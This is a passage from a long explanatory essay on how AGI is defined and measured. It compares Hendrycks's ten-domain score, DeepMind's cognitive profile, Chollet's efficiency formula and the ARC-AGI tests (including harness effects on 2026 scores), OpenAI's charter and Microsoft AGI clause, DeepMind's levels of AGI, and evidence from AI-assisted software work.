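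It is less clear that the contortion should lower the score. In the sample tasks, a system has to summarise yesterday's draft of a novel or remember a grocery list, and it could do both with a harness that saves notes to a file and shows them to the model the next day. If the standard is what a system can do, notes should count as long as they work. Hendrycks and colleagues have a reason to discount the notes, because they want to know whether a system has the underlying abilities that people have, but then two systems with the same behaviour could get different scores.

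No score appears to have been published for any 2026 model. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The following month, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence and noted that the model had not been tested directly on some of the proposed dimensions.

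Results from other benchmarks can't fill the gap. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but GPT-5 already had ten out of ten for mathematics, so this adds nothing to the total. The score stops at the human level, so it also doesn't measure how far above that level a machine might go. New points could come only from the domains where GPT-5 was weak. In October 2025 Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He has since written that newer models make him more confident in this forecast.

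### How to add up ten numbers

The total depends on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights would be reasonable. GPT-5's total could range from 0%, with all the weight on memory storage, to 100%, with all of it on mathematics. The total also depends on how the domains are divided. McGrew's list of sixteen abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one. If the definition did the same, GPT-5 would score 20% in the merged domain and about 61% overall.

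More seriously, a sum lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. A system with 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90%, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0%. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, a comparison that fits the geometric mean better than the sum they use. They warn that a system that scores 90% but can't store memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

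Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, works out what happens under stricter rules. He uses a family of averages,

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and for very negative values it approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% (its total in an earlier version of the definition) to 24%.

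Most of GPT-5's drop comes from its zero in memory storage. When p is zero or negative, a zero in any domain makes the whole average zero, so half of the range of p adds almost nothing to the score. Even the system with nine perfect domains would get only about 38% on this measure. Fourati also tried raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30% with its other scores unchanged. That adds three points to the arithmetic mean, but by his formula the stricter score more than doubles, to about 54%.

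He supports the lower figures by noting that GPT-5 also scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test, and that GPT-4 scored about 6% on another. This is weak evidence, since percentages on different tests have no common unit. If the puzzles had been slightly easier, the same models would have scored higher and the figures would not have matched.

No formula of this kind can distinguish a zero for hearing from a zero for memory. A deaf person who did perfectly at everything else would score at most 90% on the arithmetic mean and 0% on the geometric mean, yet nobody would say that this person lacked general intelligence. Amnesia is more serious. Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953, scored an above-average 112 on an IQ test two years later, but he could never live on his own again. Telling the two cases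 apart requires knowing what people use each ability for.

The choice of average affects only how far away AGI appears to be. No domain can score above 100%, so any of these averages reaches 100% only when every domain does. Khoja's threshold of 95 also rules out a score of zero in any domain, because a system that has lost fewer than five points in total must have more than half the points in each.

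### DeepMind's profile without a total

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a framework that has no total score. They say earlier attempts to measure progress toward AGI, including the ten-domain score, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

Burnell and colleagues draw their list from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science more broadly. Eight of its ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate domain for social understanding and give planning a single point. They give speed ten points, but Burnell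 and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and networks, and recommend measuring it separately.

The protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using questions that developers have not seen and an independent party has checked. The tasks should differ in format, because the quirks of one format, such as multiple choice, can raise or lower a score. Testers then give the same tasks to the representative sample of adults described earlier, and finally work out the system's percentile in each faculty. They should also report how uncertain each result is, since the same model can give very different answers to the same task.

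A percentile is clearer than a mark out of ten because it shows how a system compares with a known group, for example that it outperforms 70% of adults on memory tasks. But the aggregation problem remains within each faculty, because somebody has to decide how to combine scores for recalling facts, recalling events and remembering to do something later into one number. Burnell and colleagues suggest using statistical models that account for the difficulty of each question.

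They are less strict about memory than Hendrycks and colleagues. They argue that the distinction between short-term and long-term memory belongs to the human brain and may mean little for a machine, so a tester should measure how well the whole system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. Under such a test, a model could do well by using a good notebook.

So far the framework is a plan for measurement. The paper profiles three hypothetical systems, and there were few good tests for five of the faculties (learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition). When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework, Google offered $200,000 in prizes for designing such tests.

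### Whether machines have a g factor

The main objection to both frameworks is that a test that measures an ability in people may measure something else in a machine. CHC theory summarises differences between people, who have similar brains, the same senses and roughly comparable childhoods, and machines have none of these. A short vocabulary test is a good guide to a person's verbal ability because people who know rare words have usually read a lot and understood it. A program that looks words up in a dictionary would get full marks without that ability. Burnell and colleagues concede that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines, and that machines may have abilities that no human test measures.

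One way to investigate is to run a factor analysis on models instead of people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this with almost 600 language models and twelve tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. The scores correlated positively, as they do in people, and a general factor emerged. Larger models tended to score higher on it, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor represents intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has learned from its training.

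Later work found more structure. Jikai Jin and colleagues (2025) analysed over 1,500 models on six benchmarks. Many of the models were variants of the same few originals, and so less independent than unrelated people in a human sample. The researchers corrected for this shared origin and arrived at three factors in a causal order. General problem solving contributes to following instructions, which contributes to mathematical reasoning. The factors form a hierarchy of sorts, but they do not resemble the broad abilities of CHC theory.

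The general factor in models may simply reflect differences in scale. Training a larger model on more text usually improves both its history and its algebra, even if the two abilities have nothing in common inside the model. The two scores will then correlate across hundreds of models of different sizes. Hendrycks and colleagues summarise the finding as a strong correlation between abilities and the amount of computing used in training.

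Factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that every model lacks. If all 600 models score zero for long-term memory storage, the scores do not vary, so they cannot correlate with anything. The analysis would still find a strong general factor among the other abilities. In people, excellent reading and mathematics are good evidence that they can remember yesterday's events, but GPT-5 got full marks for both and zero for memory storage.

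The objection therefore holds against any inference from tested abilities to untested ones. It is much weaker against using CHC theory as a checklist. If AGI means matching what people can do, a list of what people can do is a sensible place to start, regardless of how the items correlate in machines. But testers have to test each item directly, because they can't rely on a few well-chosen questions to stand for a whole ability, as they can with people.

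### Where each framework sets the bar

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as an AGI when it scores 100%, which they describe as the level of a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list. A college degree does not guarantee that level, since a graduate who has forgotten calculus would lose two points. Aguilera Briones praises the definition for its precise human standard, and observes that GPT-5 clearly fails it because the whole profile has to match. He finds it unclear, however, whether performing well when prompted is enough.

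Burnell and colleagues set no pass mark. They think a system that falls behind people in any of the ten faculties lacks the generality of human intelligence, and that one above the median in all ten would probably cope well with many real-world situations. A system at the 99th percentile in every faculty could match almost anyone in the sample, but they would still want to study it further before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability.

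The two standards can give different results for the same machine. One that answered everything correctly but took an hour to reply would lose points for speed under the ten-domain score, so it could never reach 100%, but it might still be above the median in every faculty in DeepMind's profile. A fast and knowledgeable system that often misread people's intentions could lose only a point or two out of 100 under the ten-domain score, but it would fall below the median in social cognition in DeepMind's profile.

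## Efficiency in learning new skills: Chollet's measure and the ARC tests

A cognitive profile records what a system can do, but not how much knowledge or practice it needed to get there. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system turns knowledge and practice into new skills.

### How to buy skill

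If a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. The same inference fails for a machine, because its makers can give it skill by building in the knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by supplying more training data. Chollet's extreme example is a program that stores a good move for an enormous number of situations and, in a new situation, uses the move stored for the most similar one. With unlimited training data, it could master any video game while having almost no ability to generalise.

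A real example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but only in a restricted version of the game with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore separates skill from the process that produces it. When an engineer writes a program that solves one IQ-test puzzle, the intelligence is the engineer's. Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill it gains on new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Learning counts for more when the new situations differ from those the system practised on. On this view, contrary to Chen and colleagues, the chess master who needed one year is more intelligent than the equally strong one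 who needed ten.

Chollet does not present this as the only valid definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it.

### The formula

In slightly simplified notation, a system's intelligence is

I = average over tasks T of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E) ]

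The average covers a chosen set of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. For each task, θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω (omega) is the value we place on reaching that level. C is a curriculum, a sequence of situations and feedback from which the system learns. The sum includes every curriculum that leads the system to a solution, weighted by its probability p(C), so a system that learns the task only half the time gets about half the credit.

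The other three quantities use Kolmogorov complexity, as the Legg–Hutter score does, and are defined relative to the shortest program that solves the task. P, for priors, is the fraction of that program that the system's starting knowledge already supplies. E, for experience, is the relevant new information the system receives while learning, divided by the length of that program. G, the generalisation difficulty, is the fraction of the task-solving program that somebody would still have to write if they had the system's starting state and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training.

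Chollet illustrates this difficulty with points on a line. In training, a system learns that the point −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on a test point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The shortest rule that fits the training data may therefore be too simple for new cases, and G measures how much that rule is missing.

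As an example, two learners always reach the same skill on a task where G is 0.5, and θ and ω are both 1. Both start with a fifth of the solution, so P is 0.2. The fast learner absorbs the remaining four fifths in ten steps of practice, so its E is 0.8. The slow learner needs 100 steps because it has to see each piece of information six times on average before retaining it. Information counts as new each time a system sees it until the system absorbs it, so the slow learner's E is 6 × 0.8, or 4.8. The fast learner scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5 and the slow one 0.5 / (0.2 + 4.8) = 0.1. If the fast learner also practices for the other 90 steps, its score stays the same, because it learns nothing from them. A third system with the whole solution built in would score zero, since its G is zero.

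Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, for the same reason nobody can calculate a Legg–Hutter score. It also needs a choice of tasks, but Chollet makes that choice openly. He wants to measure human-like intelligence, so he gives value only to tasks that matter to people. He thinks human intelligence is general in roughly the way physical fitness is, reaching well beyond what we evolved for but covering only a small part of what is conceivable. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a modest number of points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

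### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet's practical substitute for the formula was a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each grid at most 30 cells by 30. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to recolour the largest shape or to extend a line until it hits a wall.

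The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from very early in life, such as the idea that objects persist and some basic geometry. Chollet tried to limit the puzzles to this elementary knowledge because no one can measure P, how much a person or a machine already knows about a task. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers should not help.

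ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle. Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, which now runs the tests. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take an average of about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that o3, then OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model, scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The winner of that year's ARC Prize competition reached 24%. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), the foundation announced a winning score of 91.25% on December 4, 2026.

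Some of this progress may have come from extensive training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of them, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both versions, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of plain numbers, referred in its reasoning to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours, but the instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that the model had seen ARC material in training, but not how much that material contributed to its score.

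ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until it acts. No one explains what the keys do, which shapes the player controls or how to win. The first level of each game is easy enough to teach the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers excluded letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them, so that practice on the public games would help less.

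### Counting moves against people

A player's score depends on how many actions it takes when it meets a game for the first time, including those it spends on finding out how the game works. For each level the score is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median for people who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Beating the baseline earns a little extra credit, up to a cap. Later levels carry more weight: in a game with five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth of the score and the last for five fifteenths. An AI that matched the baseline on the first three levels, needed twice as many actions on the fourth and never finished the fifth would get (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%.

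The foundation says that people can solve all the games, but a typical person may not be able to. It tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48%, so a score of 100% is well above an average person's.

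The foundation describes the action count as a single measure of data, time, computing power and risk. It covers data and risk fairly well, since every action yields information and may lose the game. It doesn't cover computing power at all. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only moves in the game count, so a machine can reason for as long as it likes between them. In terms of Chollet's formula, ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to E and relies on the games' novelty to keep P low.

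### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%. The table gives later results on the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. Its two columns show scores with different harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, while the provider adapter uses the memory features that a model's developer built for it.

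| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with the 99.9% score, and many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these two scores come from different harnesses. With the same harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise in about two months.

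With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. This surprised the foundation, which had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. GPT-6 Astra kept notes in its own compact shorthand, recording, for example, the turn number, the player's coordinates, whether the player was carrying anything and which way the player faced.

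In March the foundation had argued that the reasoning of such models depends on domain knowledge from training, whereas human reasoning does not. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to reconcile with a strong form of that claim, unless the model had trained on many similar games. Outsiders do not know what it trained on, so the result is better evidence that the model needs little experience within a game than that it started with little relevant knowledge.

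### What the adapter changes

OpenAI investigated the harness in July because GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could hardly play the games. Like other reasoning models, it writes out private reasoning before each reply. The standard harness discarded that reasoning after every action, so each turn the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and the brief notes it had attached to them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about forty grids at most.

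OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its private reasoning from turn to turn and, when the record grew too long, summarised older material instead of deleting it, a process called compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The adapter that ARC Prize later used for GPT-6 Astra does the same two things. The adapter made more difference than the amount of reasoning. According to TNW, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", against 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness.

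Whether this memory should count as part of the system being tested depends partly on the purpose of the test. A common interface makes it easier to compare models from different companies, and the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own visible notes. OpenAI replies that it trained its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and runs them that way in its products.

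For measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, OpenAI has the better argument. Chollet's formula describes a system that updates its internal state after every step of experience, so a harness that deletes much of this state tests a different system. The people who set the baseline also remembered their plans between moves, but they had no scratch pad, whereas a model using the adapter can keep an exact written record of earlier grids.

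Other harnesses supply more than memory. To demonstrate this, the foundation built one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves recorded from human players. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues have models write each game's rules as a program, check its predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. Their harness reached about 99% on the public games without changing any model's weights, but people had told the models how to approach the task. In Chollet's formula, such advice would increase P and lower the score. ARC-AGI-3 has no term for P, so the foundation has to keep these harnesses out of its official results.

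Some systems combine the two kinds of help. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry for the 2026 competition built on a freely available model and run on a single graphics card for nine hours. As it plays, it writes confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable bits of code to files, which it can consult after earlier text has left its context window. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The files are memory in the same sense as the adapter's, and the system never trains on the test games. But Frieder designed the procedure for these games and used a model trained further on records of such agents at work, so the score also reflects knowledge he put in.

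By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard harness, so the choice of harness now makes much less difference than it did in July. Neither harness tests whether playing earlier games makes a model better at later ones. Chollet's formula leaves this out too, because for simplicity he assumes that a system starts each task with only its original knowledge.

### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

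ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that saturating the test would not prove that a system was AGI. It repeated the warning when GPT-6 Astra saturated the test, at a time when OpenAI's president was saying that AGI had arrived. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

The reason is the word "any", since each game has fixed rules, a small set of actions and a goal that its designer chose. People could learn the games in minutes, so a low score was good evidence that a model lacked something people have. A perfect score shows that a model can learn games of this kind efficiently, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could learn to manage a team or nurse a patient, where feedback is slow and nobody has defined what counts as success. The foundation is now looking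 for ways to test open-ended innovation.

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, proposed a more demanding standard in a 2025 overview of AGI research. He defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and AGI as an artificial scientist. The player in ARC-AGI-3 does some of a scientist's work, since it has to form and test hypotheses about an unfamiliar world. But a scientist also has to decide which questions are worth asking, and may spend years on one that has no answer.

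Bennett's limit on resources also covers more than Chollet's formula, which counts only information. Chollet mentions computing power, time, energy and risk as possible additions. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run with the adapter cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. The foundation estimates that the energy a tester's brain used on a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. A system can therefore use fewer moves than people but far more energy.

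Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system should not have to train on the entire internet. His objection concerns the training a system receives before it is tested. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A thirteen-year-old has heard or read about 100 million words, roughly a hundred thousand times fewer.

Chollet's formula supports Bach only in part. P includes only knowledge relevant to the task, so a model that has read millions of pages of law is penalized almost nothing for them when it learns an unfamiliar game, though the same reading would count heavily on a bar exam. Bach's complaint is about the system's whole history, and by that standard the models do badly even if they learn quickly once trained. Evolution did much of a person's training in advance, but the human genome has about three billion letters of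 two bits each, or some 750 megabytes, so the knowledge a child inherits has to fit into far less space than the text a language model reads. Meeting Bach's objection would require training a model on about as much text as a child encounters and then testing it on the games, and none of the scores in the table comes from such a model.

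## The ability to do paid work: OpenAI's charter and the levels of AGI

OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This puts more weight on whether a system can do a job than on how much it had to learn first, as employers usually do when judging people. Morris and colleagues at DeepMind see it as a strength that the definition doesn't depend on how a system works inside, and another that economic value offers a possible measure. But almost every word of the definition can be read strictly or loosely.

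### Reading the charter strictly and loosely

A "highly autonomous" system might be one that finishes an assigned task without help. On a stricter reading, it would also have to work out what needs doing, as a small business owner does, and keep going for months without supervision. When OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019, *The OpenAI Mission*, by two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, repeated the definition but replaced "highly autonomous" with the weaker "automated".

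The charter's definition needs the word "autonomous" or something like it. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms, and tractors and combine harvesters now outperform people at much of what those farmers did. Without such a requirement, one could argue that machines passed the test long ago, at least for the economy of 1800.

The farm example also shows that the result depends on which year's economy one uses. When machines make one kind of work cheap, people move into other kinds. If "economically valuable work" always means whatever people are currently paid to do, machines could take over one occupation after another and never reach the threshold, because each occupation would stop counting once machines had taken it over. A fixed list of the jobs that existed in 2018 would avoid this problem, but the charter doesn't include one.

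"Outperform humans" could mean outperforming the average worker in an occupation, a very good one or the best. Performance could also be judged on quality alone or on quality for the price. A system that drafts slightly better contracts than a lawyer at ten times the cost outperforms the lawyer only if price is ignored. The human standard also depends on the person's tools. Morris and colleagues would judge the safety of a self-driving car against a person driving a car with modern safety features, because that is the realistic alternative. If the realistic alternative to an AI accountant is a human accountant who uses AI, the human standard rises whenever AI improves.

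Whether a machine does "most" of the valuable work can depend on whether one counts workers or wages. In an economy with 60 manual workers who earn $30,000 a year each and 40 office workers who earn $60,000 each, a machine that outperforms all the office workers and none of the manual workers has surpassed 40% of the workforce, but that 40% earns 57% of the wages.

The charter does not say whether physical labour counts. Morris and colleagues concede that "economically valuable work" might imply robotics, but they doubt that OpenAI meant it to, since the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant by a phrase written three years earlier, because the decision reflects what the company thought worth funding in 2021. In the example above, leaving out physical labour raises the machine's share to 100% however one counts.

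Morris and colleagues also object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. They acknowledge that the economy may reward these abilities indirectly, since creativity can produce a book that sells and emotional intelligence may help a chief executive. Another problem is that whether an activity counts as economically valuable work can depend on who does it, as when a nanny is paid to look after a child but a parent is not.

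### How the definition entered a contract

These ambiguities mattered commercially because OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, had a contract that depended on whether OpenAI achieved AGI. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. According to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to read the definition loosely and Microsoft a reason to read it strictly.

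In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the agreement combined this condition with the charter's test of outperforming humans at most valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit before 2029.

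Lawyers have good reasons to prefer a number. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* gives the example of catastrophe bonds, whose payouts depend on disasters. Issuers have moved from triggers such as total insurance losses or a government's declaration of an emergency to ones that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a given place. Buyers of experimental drugs often tie part of the price to US regulatory approval by a certain date.

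Profit is a poor measure of general intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion from a program that can only discover drugs, while another might give away a model that can do every office job and earn nothing from it. The reported condition was also hard to check, because somebody would have had to judge a system's ability to generate profits before the profits arrived.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Until AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and developers could get direct access to OpenAI's models only through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI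 or after 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to finished models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI.

The announcement did not name the panel's members or the test they would apply. The panel would also have had to choose a date for AGI's arrival. In a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time" and that people would probably not agree on the month or even the year.

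The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. On 27 April they announced new terms. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told reporters in September that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

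One commitment in the charter still depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Some rival may already meet that condition if AGI means outperforming an average office worker, but perhaps none does if the definition includes physical labour and the best human workers.

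### The levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues wanted to replace the single threshold with a series of levels. Their grid classifies systems by both performance and generality. The table gives one of their examples for each cell they could fill in September 2023.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a 1971 program that took instructions about toy blocks | ChatGPT |
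| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Apple's voice assistant | None yet |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None yet (this would be ASI) |

A general system has to reach the required performance on "most" cognitive tasks to earn a level. In 2023 ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at the competent level, but it is in the bottom row because it did worse at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

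"Levels of AGI" does not specify what share of tasks counts as "most", though it suggests a very high share below 100%. The threshold chosen can change a system's rating by two levels. Suppose a system performs at the 99th percentile on 25% of tasks, at the 90th on another 30%, at the 50th on another 33%, and below that on the remaining 12%. It reaches at least the 90th percentile on 55% of tasks and at least the 50th on 88%. If "most" means more than half, the system is an expert AGI. If it means 80%, the system is a competent AGI, and if it means 90%, the system is only an emerging AGI.

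The grid does make it easier to see where people disagree. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's threshold at level 4, which they originally called "Virtuoso", and think level 2 best fits many of the other definitions, including Legg's. The charter's wording does not require level 4, because a system that beats the median skilled worker also outperforms humans in an ordinary sense. Morris and colleagues may have chosen the higher level because of the phrase "highly autonomous" in the charter. In their separate scale of autonomy, they expect fully autonomous agents to become practical only at level 4 or 5.

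That scale runs from work with no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an independent agent. Morris and colleagues keep the scale separate from the grid because the owner of a very capable system may prefer to use it as a consultant, perhaps for safety. Under the charter, by contrast, a system without autonomy isn't AGI. The charter makes more sense if "autonomous" describes what a system could do if its owner allowed it. If the word describes how people use the system, the same model could be AGI at one company and not at another.

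Aguilera Briones praises the framework for treating autonomy explicitly, but he notes that the percentiles need to be specified further and that no formal procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Google DeepMind, which wrote the framework, also builds systems that the framework would be used to grade. The ten cognitive faculties in the later framework by Burnell and colleagues help specify the tasks.

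### Evidence from software work

Programming is a good source of evidence about paid work because code repositories record much of what programmers do. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reported their findings in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

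Both figures could be right. Suppose, for illustration, that writing code takes up 36% of the time needed to release a program, and that people spend the other 64% deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and so on. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, a 180% increase, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was. The team can then release about 30% more programs. Even if coding took no time at all, it could release only 56% more. Any slow step that AI does not speed up will limit the gain in this way.

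The bottleneck seems to have been looser at a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers there. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise. This is better evidence than a count of lines of code, since a reverted change is often a bad one. But a pull request is still an intermediate product, and one that is never reverted may be worth nothing to a customer.

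Workers' own estimates lie between the two figures in the MIT Sloan report. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. METR gives reasons to think that these estimates are too high. Its own staff gave lower figures than any other group it looked at, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. An early look at what respondents had published also suggested that the very high estimates, in particular, were exaggerated.

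### Whether slow adoption counts against intelligence

Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should depend on what a system could do, not on whether it is deployed. A system that could do a job is no less capable if a law forbids its use, a union resists it or its owner thinks it unsafe to release. Similarly, a surgeon who moves to a country that does not recognise her licence is as skilled as before, though she earns nothing from surgery.

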